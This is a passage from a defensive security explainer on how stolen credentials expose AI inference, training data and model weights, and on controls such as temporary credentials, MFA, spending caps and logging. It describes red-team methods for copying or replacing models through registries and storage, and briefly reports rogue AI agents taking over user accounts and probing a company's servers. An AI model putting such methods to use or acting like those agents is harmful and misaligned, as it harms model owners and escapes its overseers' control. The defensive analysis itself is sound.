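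An inference server has to read the weights to run the model, so its service account needs read access to them, which users don't need. An intruder who steals a user's key can send prompts, while one who takes over the server can probably copy the model.

Write permission can also let an intruder run code. Some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the file. An intruder who can replace such a file in a registry may therefore be able to run commands on every machine that loads it. Intruders who want to keep their access often leave behind altered models or poisoned training data, according to MITRE, and revoking the stolen key does not remove these.

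A data scientist's account often has all four permissions, because its owner may read training data, start a job on the cluster, save the result to the registry and send the new model test prompts on an ordinary day. The service account of a release pipeline, which tests and publishes models automatically, can have nearly as many permissions.

### IBM's attacks on training systems

*Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, describes seven attack scenarios that all depend on the attacker obtaining valid credentials. Hawkins is a member of X-Force Red, an IBM team that companies hire to attack their own systems, and the team has carried out these scenarios for clients. The scenarios cover MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and stores the resulting models, and two cloud services for building models, Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning.

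| Platform | Credential the team used | Permission it gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | A password left in a data scientist's notebook | Login to the MLflow server | Copied models |
| SageMaker | A token for the company's source code, found on a shared drive | Changing the training code | Ran code on a training machine |
| SageMaker | Amazon keys from a public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker | Ran code on a notebook machine with full control of it |
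| SageMaker | Amazon keys from a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and to storage | Copied a model |
| SageMaker | Stolen Amazon keys | Read-only access to SageMaker, full access to storage | Replaced a model with a file that ran the team's code |
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | The data scientist's own permissions | Copied and replaced a model |

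Read-only access to SageMaker was enough to steal a model, though administrators often treat such access as safe. Replacing a model required no permission to change anything in SageMaker itself. SageMaker's registry keeps a record of each model, but the files are in Amazon's general storage service, where the team overwrote them. If a company carefully controls its registry but lets many accounts write to the storage behind it, its models can still be replaced.

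To get into MLflow, the team first used a data scientist's stolen login to open a notebook in Azure Machine Learning, where it found the MLflow password in plain text. A list of that account's permissions would not have included MLflow. Defenders therefore need to know which other credentials an account's holder can read, as well as what the account itself is permitted to reach.

In the source-code attack, the team reached the training machine by changing the code it ran, without needing a login for it. Training systems often fetch the latest code and run it automatically. Their settings frequently contain credentials for other systems, including model registries and company data stores.

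These are demonstrations, and Hawkins does not say how many clients the team attacked, how often it failed or whether anyone noticed. In his example of model "poisoning", the team replaced the whole model file with one that opened a remote connection, which would probably have stopped the model from working. The scenarios therefore show that an intruder with a stolen account can deliver malicious code through a registry, but not that the intruder could quietly change a model's answers, which usually takes machine-learning skill.

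Hawkins recommends giving people who work on training systems the same protection as database administrators, with MFA, tokens that expire and, if possible, separate accounts for that work. He says notebooks should contain no passwords, run with few permissions and accept connections only from known addresses. For stored models, he recommends restricting access by address, logging it, checking files for tampering and deleting old versions.

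MFA would have done little against most of these attacks. All four SageMaker scenarios began with keys or tokens that work without a sign-in. In the Azure scenario, the team used phishing in which the attacker starts a sign-in and tricks the victim into approving it on the genuine site, where the victim may also complete the MFA check. Restricting access by IP address would have helped more, because keys copied from a public website would have failed on the attacker's own machine.

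### How long a model takes to copy

The earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes about 19 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to a lower rate increases that time proportionally.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 19 minutes |
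| 100 megabits per second | About 3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 31 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 13 days |

A limit on transfer speed gives the owner time to notice the theft and stop it, but doesn't prevent it on its own. At one gigabit per second, the copy finishes before most security teams have read the first alert, while at ten megabits per second they have more than a day after the alert to respond.

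A server that returns only text can work under a tight bandwidth limit. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so ten megabits per second is enough for roughly 200 such answers every second. Training clusters are harder to restrict because they constantly move large files, so their limit has to apply only to traffic that leaves the organisation's network.

Limiting outbound bandwidth does little to protect small models. An intruder could copy out a 500-megabyte fraud detector in under seven minutes even at ten megabits per second. An intruder who can run code on the system that hosts a large model can shrink the model before copying it. Rounding each weight to four bits reduces a 140-gigabyte model to 35 gigabytes and cuts the transfer time to a quarter, with some loss of quality.

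A limit on data transfers also works only on the route it covers. Someone with a stolen storage key can download weights directly from the cloud provider, bypassing the owner's servers. A limit on the training machines would not have slowed the SageMaker theft in Hawkins's study.

### Exposed Hugging Face tokens

Lanyado (2023), *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports the best-known measurement of write access to published models, from November 2023. The security company Lasso searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that people had left in public files, checked each one with Hugging Face's identity service, and found 1,681 that still worked.

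Of these, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's pages. The rest could presumably change only their owners' personal projects. The 77 included tokens for some of the most important publishers of open models at the time: Meta (Llama 2), EleutherAI (Pythia) and BigScience (Bloom). Lasso proved its access to Meta's page by creating an empty project called "test". It could also have changed 14 datasets that each had tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

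The tokens could also read more than 10,000 private models. Lanyado writes that Lasso was able to "steal" them (quotation marks in the original) and reports downloading one of Microsoft's as a test. The study counts what a thief could have reached but does not show that any thief had already reached it.

Lasso could reach Microsoft's model because of a fault in how Hugging Face had retired an older kind of token, which belonged to a whole organisation. The servers no longer accepted these tokens for writing, but reading was blocked only by the software that users install on their own computers, and Lasso got past the block by editing that software. Hugging Face then fixed the fault, and many of the organisations that Lasso warned revoked their tokens the same day.

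Hugging Face made larger changes in 2024, after the separate leak from Spaces. According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), it removed organisation tokens and improved its detection of leaked tokens, which it now cancels without waiting for the owner. It also made fine-grained tokens the default. The owner of a fine-grained token chooses which projects it can access and what it can do there, whereas a "classic" write token can change everything its owner can.

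Hugging Face planned to retire classic tokens "in the near future", but its administrator guide, *Tokens Management*, still lists them as accepted by default. An organisation on a paid plan can refuse them or require an administrator to approve each token. Until it does either, an attacker with one member's leaked classic token may still be able to replace the organisation's models.

### Handing over models by consent

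A user can also give an intruder access to stored models without losing a password or key. MITRE records an exercise of this kind, AML.CS0018, involving Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's machines and lets people share them by link.

The attacker shares a notebook that looks useful but contains malicious code or downloads a file that does. The notebook requests access to the user's Google Drive, which is normal because many people keep training data and save finished models there. Google shows a warning and asks the user to confirm. If the user agrees, the code can search the whole Drive for model files and send them to the attacker.

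MFA offers no protection here, because the genuine owner has already signed in and approves the request. A user who only wants to save one result still gives the notebook permission to read, change and delete every file in the Drive, so the attacker could replace a model as well as copy it.

### Confirmed cases in 2025 and 2026

The strongest confirmed case is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and was one of the AI platforms that disclosed break-ins in October 2026. On 6 October, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company at first knew only that keys and tokens customers had stored for evaluation jobs had been accessed, and had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

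A month later, Fireworks confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete" could mean that training was unfinished, and a version saved near the end of training may be almost as good as the final model. It could also mean that files were missing, in which case the model may not run at all.

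The case is harder to interpret because of a second break-in on 24 October, when an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the earlier misuse of credentials, but *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists the data from both break-ins together. The same article reports that Fireworks temporarily turned off self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some of its services, which removed one way for someone with a customer's login to take data out.

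Customers' data also leaked. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the exposed files included conversations with the AI assistant in its workplace app. Notion had sent them to Fireworks for sorting into categories, and most had no label showing who wrote them. Another customer, the coding company Cursor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of recorded coding sessions. David reports that credentials in those recordings led to a tampered Claude Code extension, which Cursor distributed for about 11 hours on 29 October.

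Cursor's case resembles the attack on Amazon Q in July 2025. In both, an attacker used a working credential to alter a published software product that calls a model, rather than the model itself.

A serious intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, rather than with a valid account. The intruder then collected credentials from that machine and used them to enter several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms access to some internal datasets and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Two months earlier, rogue AI agents from OpenAI had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers, apparently without breaking in, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

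There is little evidence of stolen accounts being used to reach weights, training data or published models. One company has confirmed that an intruder misused credentials to reach model weights, though those weights were incomplete. No well-documented case from these two years shows anyone altering a published model through a stolen account. Stolen inference is much better documented, with usage charges of up to $1 million at single organisations and a lawsuit that names alleged resellers.

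### Why such thefts might go unseen

Stolen inference eventually shows up on the account owner's bill, but a stolen copy of a model may be harder to notice. At an illustrative price of nine cents a gigabyte, copying a 140-gigabyte model would add only $12.60 to the bill, and the original would still be in place.

The theft may not be visible in the logs either. Cloud storage services often record individual file reads only if the customer turns this on, and Hawkins notes that an MLflow server needs extra settings to log requests properly. Even a complete log may show only a data scientist's account making its usual weekly download of a model. Uber, another company that traced a breach to Fireworks, had built a cloud environment for its AI supplier. David reports that an intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without triggering Uber's alerts.

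Early findings can also be wrong. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about stolen data that turned out to be artificial test data. Six days later, it confirmed that a larger set had been stolen, including the customers' conversations. A company that stops investigating after a reassuring first finding may never learn that a model was stolen.

Some victims may know about a breach and not disclose it. Uber filed notices about the licence data with state attorneys general, but US breach laws mostly protect personal information, so a company that lost only weights might have no duty to tell the public. Even the owner could miss tampering, because a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs can pass ordinary tests.

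These thefts may also be rare. Stolen API keys are easy to sell, whereas a stolen model needs expensive hardware and a buyer who isn't satisfied with open models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks considers its break-ins part of the wider wave of LLMjacking, so the intruders may have had little interest in the weights they reached. A government that wanted a rival's model would have a different motive, and good reason to keep the copy secret.

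## How should access be set up so that a leaked credential is worth little?

An owner may not notice a theft in time, so it makes sense to limit in advance how long each credential works, where it works from and what it permits. The most useful change is to remove stored keys, which leaves a thief none to copy. The remaining controls limit what someone can do with a credential that leaks anyway.

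### Temporary credentials in place of stored keys

A cloud provider can identify a program running on its platform by the program's machine or service account. In workload identity federation, a model provider accepts that identity and issues the program a temporary credential, so the developer has no API key to store. Anthropic released this for general use on 17 June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026).

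Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains the set-up. An administrator registers an identity provider, meaning the outside service that vouches for the program, such as Google Cloud or GitHub. The administrator then creates a service account at Anthropic and writes a rule that links the two. After that, the exchange works as follows:

1. The identity provider gives the program a signed token that names the provider and the program.
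2. The program sends this token to Anthropic, together with the number of the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the identity provider's public keys and compares the details in the token with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account, which lasts one hour by default.
5. The program sends the access token with each request and repeats the exchange shortly before it expires.

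The administrator can set the access token's lifetime anywhere from one minute to 24 hours. A thief who copies the token can use it until it expires, and one who controls the machine can keep requesting new ones. But a copy found in an old commit or container image after it expires no longer works.

By default, the access token has the same permissions as an ordinary API key, so the exchange limits how long a thief can use a stolen token but not what the thief can do with it. A careless rule can also accept the wrong program. In an example in OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, a GitHub project gets a token only when it runs code from its main branch, which its maintainers have normally reviewed. If the rule accepted every branch, anyone able to add one might get a token too.

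OpenAI also offers a stricter version that uses certificates. The program has to present its certificate when it asks for the token and again with every request, so a thief can't use a stolen token without also having the certificate's private key.

Other providers have their own versions. Google Cloud's *Keyless API authentication* describes an exchange for programs that run on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud or on a company's own servers. On Azure, a program can use a managed identity, a service account whose credentials Microsoft creates and renews. Hugging Face's version, which its *Changelog* dates to 8 June 2026, lets a build server publish a model without a stored token. A leaked temporary token works for about an hour and for one project, according to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*.

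Amazon Web Services (AWS) also prefers temporary credentials from a role, but it has added API keys for Bedrock because some packaged software accepts nothing else. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes two kinds. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours. A long-term key lasts at least a day and can be set never to expire; the one in AWS's sample log entry expires in 2125. Either kind may have broad permissions. A short-term key has the same permissions as the role that created it, and a long-term key from the Bedrock console comes with a policy that also covers some actions in identity management, encryption and virtual servers.

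A program switched to temporary credentials may keep using its old API key. Anthropic's software looks for an ordinary API key before it tries the exchange for a temporary credential, so an old key left in the program's settings stays in use and nothing appears to be wrong. Anthropic advises developers to set up the exchange, check which credential the program uses, delete the old key everywhere, and only then revoke it.

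The exchange also adds a point of failure. Anthropic's software first tries to renew the token two minutes before it expires. If it still has no new token 30 seconds before expiry, requests start to fail. An outage at the identity provider could therefore stop a chatbot within about an hour, whereas one that used a stored key would keep working.

### MFA that a fake website can't capture

People still have to sign in, if only to the console where they create keys and write access rules. An attacker can run a fake sign-in page and pass the victim's password and phone code to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA stops this attack because the person's device uses a private key to sign a message that includes the website's address. The real site rejects a signature made on the fake page because it contains the wrong address.

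This doesn't protect a session cookie after sign-in. It also doesn't stop the trick IBM's team used on a data scientist, in which the victim approves the attacker's sign-in on the genuine site. Administrators have to turn off that kind of sign-in separately.

Account recovery is another weak point. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) used test accounts on 71 websites to examine what happens when a user loses the second factor. On many of them, access to the account's e-mail was enough to turn MFA off. A stricter procedure prevents this but locks out more people who have really lost their phone.

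### Microsoft's study of MFA

The largest set of numbers comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), by six Microsoft researchers. They studied business accounts in Azure Active Directory, the company's sign-in service, between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and decided which ones an intruder had entered.

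Reviewers see only a small share of break-ins, so the researchers estimated that share from a random sample of accounts and used it to scale up the number of confirmed cases.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all compromised accounts | About 2.6% | About 0.2% |
| Estimated number of compromised accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
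| Compromised accounts as a share of all accounts | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%. The researchers' scaling accounts for part of this. They multiplied the confirmed cases without MFA by about 466 and those with MFA by only 39, which widened the difference between the groups from a factor of ten to a factor of 119. They don't explain why reviewers caught a much larger share of the cases with MFA. With the same multiplier for both groups, the reduction would still be about 91%.

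The researchers also didn't assign MFA at random. Organisations that require it probably take other precautions, and the estimated effect of MFA includes the effect of those precautions.

In a second part of the study, the researchers looked at 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked in the same months. They found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had tried the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's own authenticator app in just under 1%. The researchers call the 98.6% a reduction in risk, but it is only the share of attacks that failed, because this part of the study had no comparison group without MFA.

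Extra checks at sign-in are less effective against skilled attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which such checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

These percentages apply to logins where someone enters a stolen password and the service asks for a second factor. They don't apply to a bare API key, because a model provider doesn't ask a program for a second factor. A stolen key with no other restrictions therefore works on the first attempt. MFA does protect the console, where someone with a stolen password could otherwise create new keys.

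The cloud providers' own MFA requirements also apply only to people signing in. Dark Reading reported that in 2024 Amazon began requiring MFA for the most powerful user of certain accounts, and Microsoft for anyone signing in to Azure's administration pages. Google Cloud began enforcing it for personal accounts in May 2025 and set 15 September 2026 as the earliest date for business accounts with a Google password. Companies whose staff sign in through another system have no date yet, although the plan in Google Cloud (2024) was to include them by the end of 2025. Google's requirement doesn't directly affect service accounts or programs that are already running.

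### Narrow roles, known networks and approved models

A chatbot's role usually needs permission to run one model, but not to list storage buckets, create users or turn on new services. Two experiments described earlier suggest how much these limits matter. The permissions on Entro's planted Amazon keys blocked hundreds of attempts to run models, and every drained AI key in the Stony Brook experiment had unrestricted permissions.

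Yankulin's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* advises owners to create each Google key in a dedicated project and restrict it to the services it needs. Google's console no longer allows completely unrestricted keys, but some still start out broad. For example, a key created through Firebase permits 24 services, including databases.

The owner can also restrict a key to certain callers. Google lets the owner list the allowed network addresses, websites or mobile apps, with one type per key. For a server, network addresses are the best choice, since Google then refuses requests from a thief who copies the key to another computer. A website restriction is weaker because the calling program supplies the website's name, so a thief's program can supply the same one.

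A list of allowed addresses does not stop an intruder who is already inside the network, like the one on the LiteLLM machine. It also blocks legitimate requests when a server moves or an engineer works from somewhere new.

Intruders often turn on models or use regions that the victim never used, and a company can block these in advance. On AWS, a service control policy limits permissions in every account it covers, whatever the roles in those accounts allow. The policy can deny all models and regions except the approved ones. With conditions that AWS (2025) introduced, it can also set a maximum age for long-term Bedrock keys or refuse them entirely. Administrators can't stop anyone from creating short-term keys, which the user's own computer generates, but they can refuse requests that use them.

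Blocks on regions and models need testing because a model service may process a request in a different region from the one that received it. In AWS's sample log entry, a request arrives in Virginia and runs in Oregon, so a policy that allowed only Virginia could break the application that sent it. Developers also have to wait for approval before they can try a newly released model.

### Separate accounts for inference, training and weights

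If a data scientist's usual permissions are divided among several accounts, one leaked credential gives a thief only some of them. The customer-facing program gets an account that can send prompts. Training jobs get another, which can read training data and save new versions of the model to a temporary area. The finished weights go into a separate cloud account or project, where only the inference server can read them and only the release pipeline can replace them.

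The split has to include the storage behind the registry, which is where IBM's team replaced a model.

OpenAI recommends a dedicated account for each application and separate ones for testing and production. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends one token for each use, so that the owner can cancel a leaked one without interrupting the rest, and fine-grained tokens for anything in production. Since June 2026, organisations on Hugging Face's Enterprise plan have also been able to create service accounts that belong to the organisation, so automated jobs need not depend on one employee's personal token.

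Separating permissions slows researchers down, because someone who used to train, inspect and publish a model under one login now needs several roles. Requiring approval for tokens in a Hugging Face organisation also causes delays, because a new token can't reach the organisation's models until an administrator approves it.

### Secret scanning with automatic revocation

Some stored keys will remain, and some will end up in public. GitHub searches public projects for strings in the format of known providers' keys. When it finds an Anthropic key, it forwards the key to Anthropic, which revokes it and notifies the owner (GitHub, 2024). Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* describes the revocation as automatic. Automatic revocation avoids the slowest step in the earlier studies, in which owners received a warning but left the key active for months.

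Google told The Hacker News (2026) that it detects and blocks leaked keys used in attempts to reach Gemini. Hugging Face lets anyone who finds a leaked token report it through an API, which cancels the token at once and e-mails its owner. The API returns the same response whether or not the token existed, so a thief can't use it to check which tokens are live.

Scanning finds leaked keys only in the places it covers. GitHub charges for scanning private projects, and no scan of GitHub will find a key inside a mobile app or on a laptop with malware. Revocation also has to be fast, since a bot may test a key within seconds of its publication. GitHub and Anthropic give no figure for the time between a leak and revocation, so it isn't clear how often they revoke a key before a thief uses it.

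Automatic revocation also stops every legitimate program that uses the key, without warning. When Amazon finds one of its general access keys in public, it instead attaches a policy that blocks some risky actions but leaves the key active.

### Hard spending caps and alerts

A hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests once spending reaches the limit, while a spending alert only sends a message and lets the model keep running. According to The Hacker News, the Google customer with the $82,000 bill normally spent $180 a month. A working cap of $500 would have prevented over 99% of that loss, even if it took effect a few minutes late.

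OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests continue past a customer's monthly spend limit unless the customer also turns on enforcement. Even then, spending can slightly exceed the limit. OpenAI also assigns each customer a separate maximum monthly usage.

OpenAI's project budget setting has reportedly changed, so customers shouldn't rely on their memory of how it works. In May 2024, Willison's *OpenAI* quoted the company's statement that it would reject requests above a project's budget. A later forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a statement that requests continue and the budget only triggers alerts. The software company Torii reports that OpenAI brought hard caps back on 22 July 2026.

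Anthropic automatically caps most customers' monthly spending. Its *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers, and none for customers with custom terms. A company on the top tier that normally spends $2,000 a month could lose almost $198,000 before the cap applied, so it should set its own lower limit. It can also set limits for each workspace, a subdivision of its account. Anthropic also restricts how quickly a customer's use of a model can grow from one minute to the next, which slows a thief who starts at full speed.

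Google introduced optional monthly spending caps for Gemini projects in March 2026. Stephen and Babar (2026) warn in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and that the customer pays for usage during the delay. At the rate of $6,250 an hour worked out earlier, ten minutes of usage would cost about $1,040. Google also enforces a maximum for the whole billing account, which rises automatically as the customer spends more.

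Two forum posts describe the two ways these caps can fail, by letting charges exceed the limit or by blocking requests before spending reaches it. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a customer with a limit of €600 reports charges of €1,006.55. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), another customer reports that Google blocked the account's requests for more than eight days, although the customer had spent only about $250 of an expected $2,000. Both are individual complaints without a reply from Google.

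Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists spending caps for the Gemini API, the service formerly called Vertex AI, and two services that run customers' programs. Each cap covers one service in one project, so a thief who can create projects may be able to get around it. Torii describes a newer Amazon control that limits the cost of a single agent run. This helps with an agent stuck in a loop, but probably does little against a thief who sends many separate requests.

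A spending cap cuts off real customers along with the thief. Once an Anthropic customer reaches its tier's cap, service stays off until the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. A thief can therefore cause an outage by using up the budget. Separate caps for each application keep the outage small, and an alert set well below the cap gives somebody a chance to act before service stops.

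### What the providers leave on by default

| Provider | Way to avoid a stored key | What a stored key can do by default | Spending control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Role with temporary credentials | Long-term keys work unless an administrator denies them | Budget alerts; a limit on single agent runs |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Managed identity | Keys work until an administrator turns them off | Budget alerts; limits on tokens per minute |
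| Google Gemini | Exchange through Google Cloud | New keys belong to a service account and work only for Gemini | Account maximum on; project cap optional |
| OpenAI | Token or certificate exchange | Keys work alongside the exchange | Assigned maximum on; hard cap optional |
| Anthropic | Token exchange | Keys work alongside the exchange | Tier cap on, except with custom terms; lower limits optional |
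| Hugging Face | Token exchange for build servers | Broad read and write tokens work | Not relevant to downloading or publishing models |

All six offer a way to work without a stored key, but none requires it for every program, probably because a mandatory change would break existing software. Google has gone furthest in replacing its old keys. In *Account restricted to AQ. keys*, a developer complains that Google now issues only the new type, which Google's own API then rejected.

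Some stricter settings cost money. Hugging Face, for example, lets an organisation's administrators revoke a member's token only if the organisation has an Enterprise plan.

### Official guidance and RAND's security levels

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else. The agencies recommend setting permissions by role and having administrators use multi-factor authentication and dedicated secure computers. Most of this would suit any important server. More specifically for AI systems, they recommend storing model weights in an isolated, tightly restricted part of the network or in hardware built to protect secrets.

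*AI Data Security*, a companion paper from May 2025, covers the data used to train and operate models. It supplements the advice on accounts with digital signatures and records of origin, which help an owner discover that someone has altered a dataset.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the think tank RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, several of which use stolen or guessed credentials. It also defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

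| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and hardening the software people use to access the model. Their security levels rest on expert judgement rather than measured rates of theft, but they are still useful for deciding how much to spend. A thief who resells inference is at most an SL3 problem, and most of the controls in this section target that kind of attacker. A state that wants a particular model can recruit an employee or attack the hardware, and narrow roles won't stop either.

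MITRE's ATLAS entry for valid accounts, AML.T0012, is less practical than the older one in ATT&CK. The ATLAS mitigation for access to production models, AML.M0019, doesn't cover key lifetimes or spending. A third-party copy of the catalogue from May 2026 lists no mitigations for AML.T0012, so defenders should check MITRE's own release.

### A chatbot's account before and after

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on Google Cloud. The chatbot uses a small Gemini model and costs $600 a month. The same cloud project stores a 140-gigabyte model that the retailer trained on its own sales records.

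At first, the chatbot signs in with a service account key that is stored in a file and never expires. The developer who set up the account was in a hurry and gave it a role that lets it change almost anything in the project. The retailer's budget alert goes to the finance department.

The retailer then deletes the key and attaches the service account to the chatbot's server, which receives temporary credentials from Google. The new role can only run models, and a company-wide policy allows only one model. Google refuses requests from outside the company's network. The retailer moves the trained model to a separate project and caps the chatbot's project at $1,000 a month.

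| What a thief tries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use a copied credential elsewhere | Works until someone deletes the key | Fails outside the network, and the credential expires within about an hour |
| Run expensive models | Works, up to the account's limits | Fails; only the small model runs |
| Copy the trained model | Takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second | Fails |
| Replace the trained model | Works | Fails |
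| Create another key for later | Works | Fails |
| Take over the chatbot's server | Gives the thief all of the above | Lets the thief run the small model up to the cap and read customers' messages |

Before the changes, a key leaked on a Friday evening and used for 60 hours at $6,250 an hour would cost $375,000. After the changes, a thief who took over the server could spend what remained of the $1,000, plus a little more before the cap took effect.

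Some risk remains, as the last row of the table shows. The chatbot has to read customers' messages to answer them, so whoever controls its server can read them too. Once the thief reaches the cap, the chatbot stops answering customers until someone raises the cap. The retailer also has to find every other program that used the old key, which may take longer than all the other changes together.

### Does model hosting need controls of its own?

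Some security specialists see nothing new in these attacks. Most of the intrusions in the earlier sections began with faults that auditors have warned about for decades, such as a published key, an overly broad role or a supplier whose access nobody removed. The controls that would have stopped them are ordinary, and many companies already have staff who know how to run them. Separate rules for AI could distract those staff from the basics, or lead each of two teams to assume the other is managing the cloud roles. Sean Malone's remark that the attack on the LiteLLM machine followed a familiar pattern fits this view.

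Others argue that an ordinary review misses what is different about models. Truffle Security concludes from the Google keys that when a company adds AI to an existing platform, old credentials can gain permissions without anyone noticing. Stolen inference can also cost more in a weekend than most small companies expect to lose in a year, and revoking a key doesn't bring back copied weights. Agents are another problem because they may hold a credential while reading text written by strangers.

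Temporary credentials, narrow roles and address limits work for a model as they do for a database, but administrators have to configure them with models in mind. A general policy against excess permissions doesn't specify which models to approve, and an ordinary monthly budget alert is too slow for a service that can cost thousands of dollars an hour.

Microsoft's study measured how well MFA protects people's accounts, but no comparable measurement seems to exist for spending caps, blocked models or separate weight storage. The case for these additional controls is based on how the systems work and on incidents in which the controls were missing.

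For a company that only buys inference, ordinary identity security with a hard spending cap and a list of approved models should cover most of the risk at a modest cost. A developer whose main asset is its model weights has reason to go further by isolating their storage, limiting outgoing traffic and letting very few people read the files. These controls will slow its researchers every day, and how much delay the developer should accept depends on what the model would be worth to a thief.

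## How can defenders tell a stolen account from its owner, and what should they do next?

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with an account, but the server still grants every request that the account is allowed to make. Most security alarms respond to a failure, such as a wrong password or a refused request, but a thief with a valid account may never cause such a failure. Usually a detail such as unfamiliar software or activity at an odd hour reveals the thief, but defenders can recognize it as unusual only if they know how the account normally behaves.

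Unusual activity is easier to spot in a program's account than in a person's. A chatbot's service account calls the same model from the same server all day, so a request from a home network stands out. A researcher travels, changes projects and tries new models, so a new location or model is weaker evidence that the account was stolen.

An intruder can also choose some of the details, such as the session name. In its guide to investigations, AWS describes someone who entered a storage account through a role and named the session "dev-migration-script", which looked like routine work. Investigators recognised the name as false only after they checked the company's deployment records and found no such migration.

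### What the logs record

The main log on Amazon Web Services is CloudTrail, a record of requests to Amazon's services.

| Event | Where AWS records it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in to the web console | CloudTrail | Yes |
| New users, keys and permissions | CloudTrail | Yes |
| Call to a Bedrock model | CloudTrail | Yes |
| Text of the prompt and the answer | Bedrock's model invocation log | No |
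| Reading, copying or replacing one stored file | CloudTrail data events, or the storage service's access log | No |
| Network connections to and from a server | Flow logs | No |

The other large clouds have similar gaps. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but for most services it logs data reads and model calls only if the customer turns on a separate log. Azure logs changes to a customer's services, but the customer must enable a separate setting to store individual requests. An organisation that runs its own inference server has only the logs it sets up itself.

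The missing file records matter most when an intruder steals model weights. In the scenario with the false migration, CloudTrail shows the intruder listing the stored files, then no activity for 14 minutes, then the deletion of three files in 13 seconds. AWS interprets the pause as preparation. But the extract it prints from the storage service's own log shows that about three minutes into the pause, the intruder copied a financial report and a customer database, which an investigator with only CloudTrail would have missed.

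Prompt logging stores everything that customers and staff send to the model, so the company has another collection of sensitive text to protect. Without it, though, the company can still count an intruder's requests but can't read them. In 2024, Sysdig saw some intruders check whether prompt logging was on. It makes sense to send logs to a separate account that the people and programs being monitored can't change, and to raise an alarm when anyone turns a log off.

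### A web server's role in a browser

A second scenario in AWS's guide shows how defenders can identify a theft by combining separate log entries. An outsider used a flaw in a web application to make the server fetch addresses the outsider chose, an attack called server-side request forgery. A machine on AWS gets its role's temporary credentials from an internal address, the metadata service, so the outsider made the application fetch them from there.

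| Time (UTC) | Entry in CloudTrail | What was odd about it |
|---|---|---|
| 15:53:49 | The role tries to create a user called "adm1n"; AWS refuses | A web server has no reason to create users, and the name imitates "admin" |
| 15:59:29 | The role signs in to the web console without MFA | The request came from a browser on Windows |
| 17:20:00 | The role lists Bedrock's models in another region | The role had never needed Bedrock |
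| 17:25:48 | The role runs a model, with 944 tokens in and 126 out | An intruder was now using the model |

All four entries show the same role and the same server. Three of the four requests succeeded, and the model call cost a fraction of a cent, so a spending alert would not have caught it. The strongest clue is the browser sign-in, because a web server doesn't open a browser. A rule that checks whether each service account is using its normal software could have raised an alarm at 15:59, almost an hour and a half before the intruder ran a model.

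The customer confirmed that the role had no business reason to use Bedrock. AWS suspects that the intruder switched regions because companies often monitor their secondary regions less closely. A company should therefore collect logs from every region, including those it doesn't use.

### How thieves test a key for Bedrock

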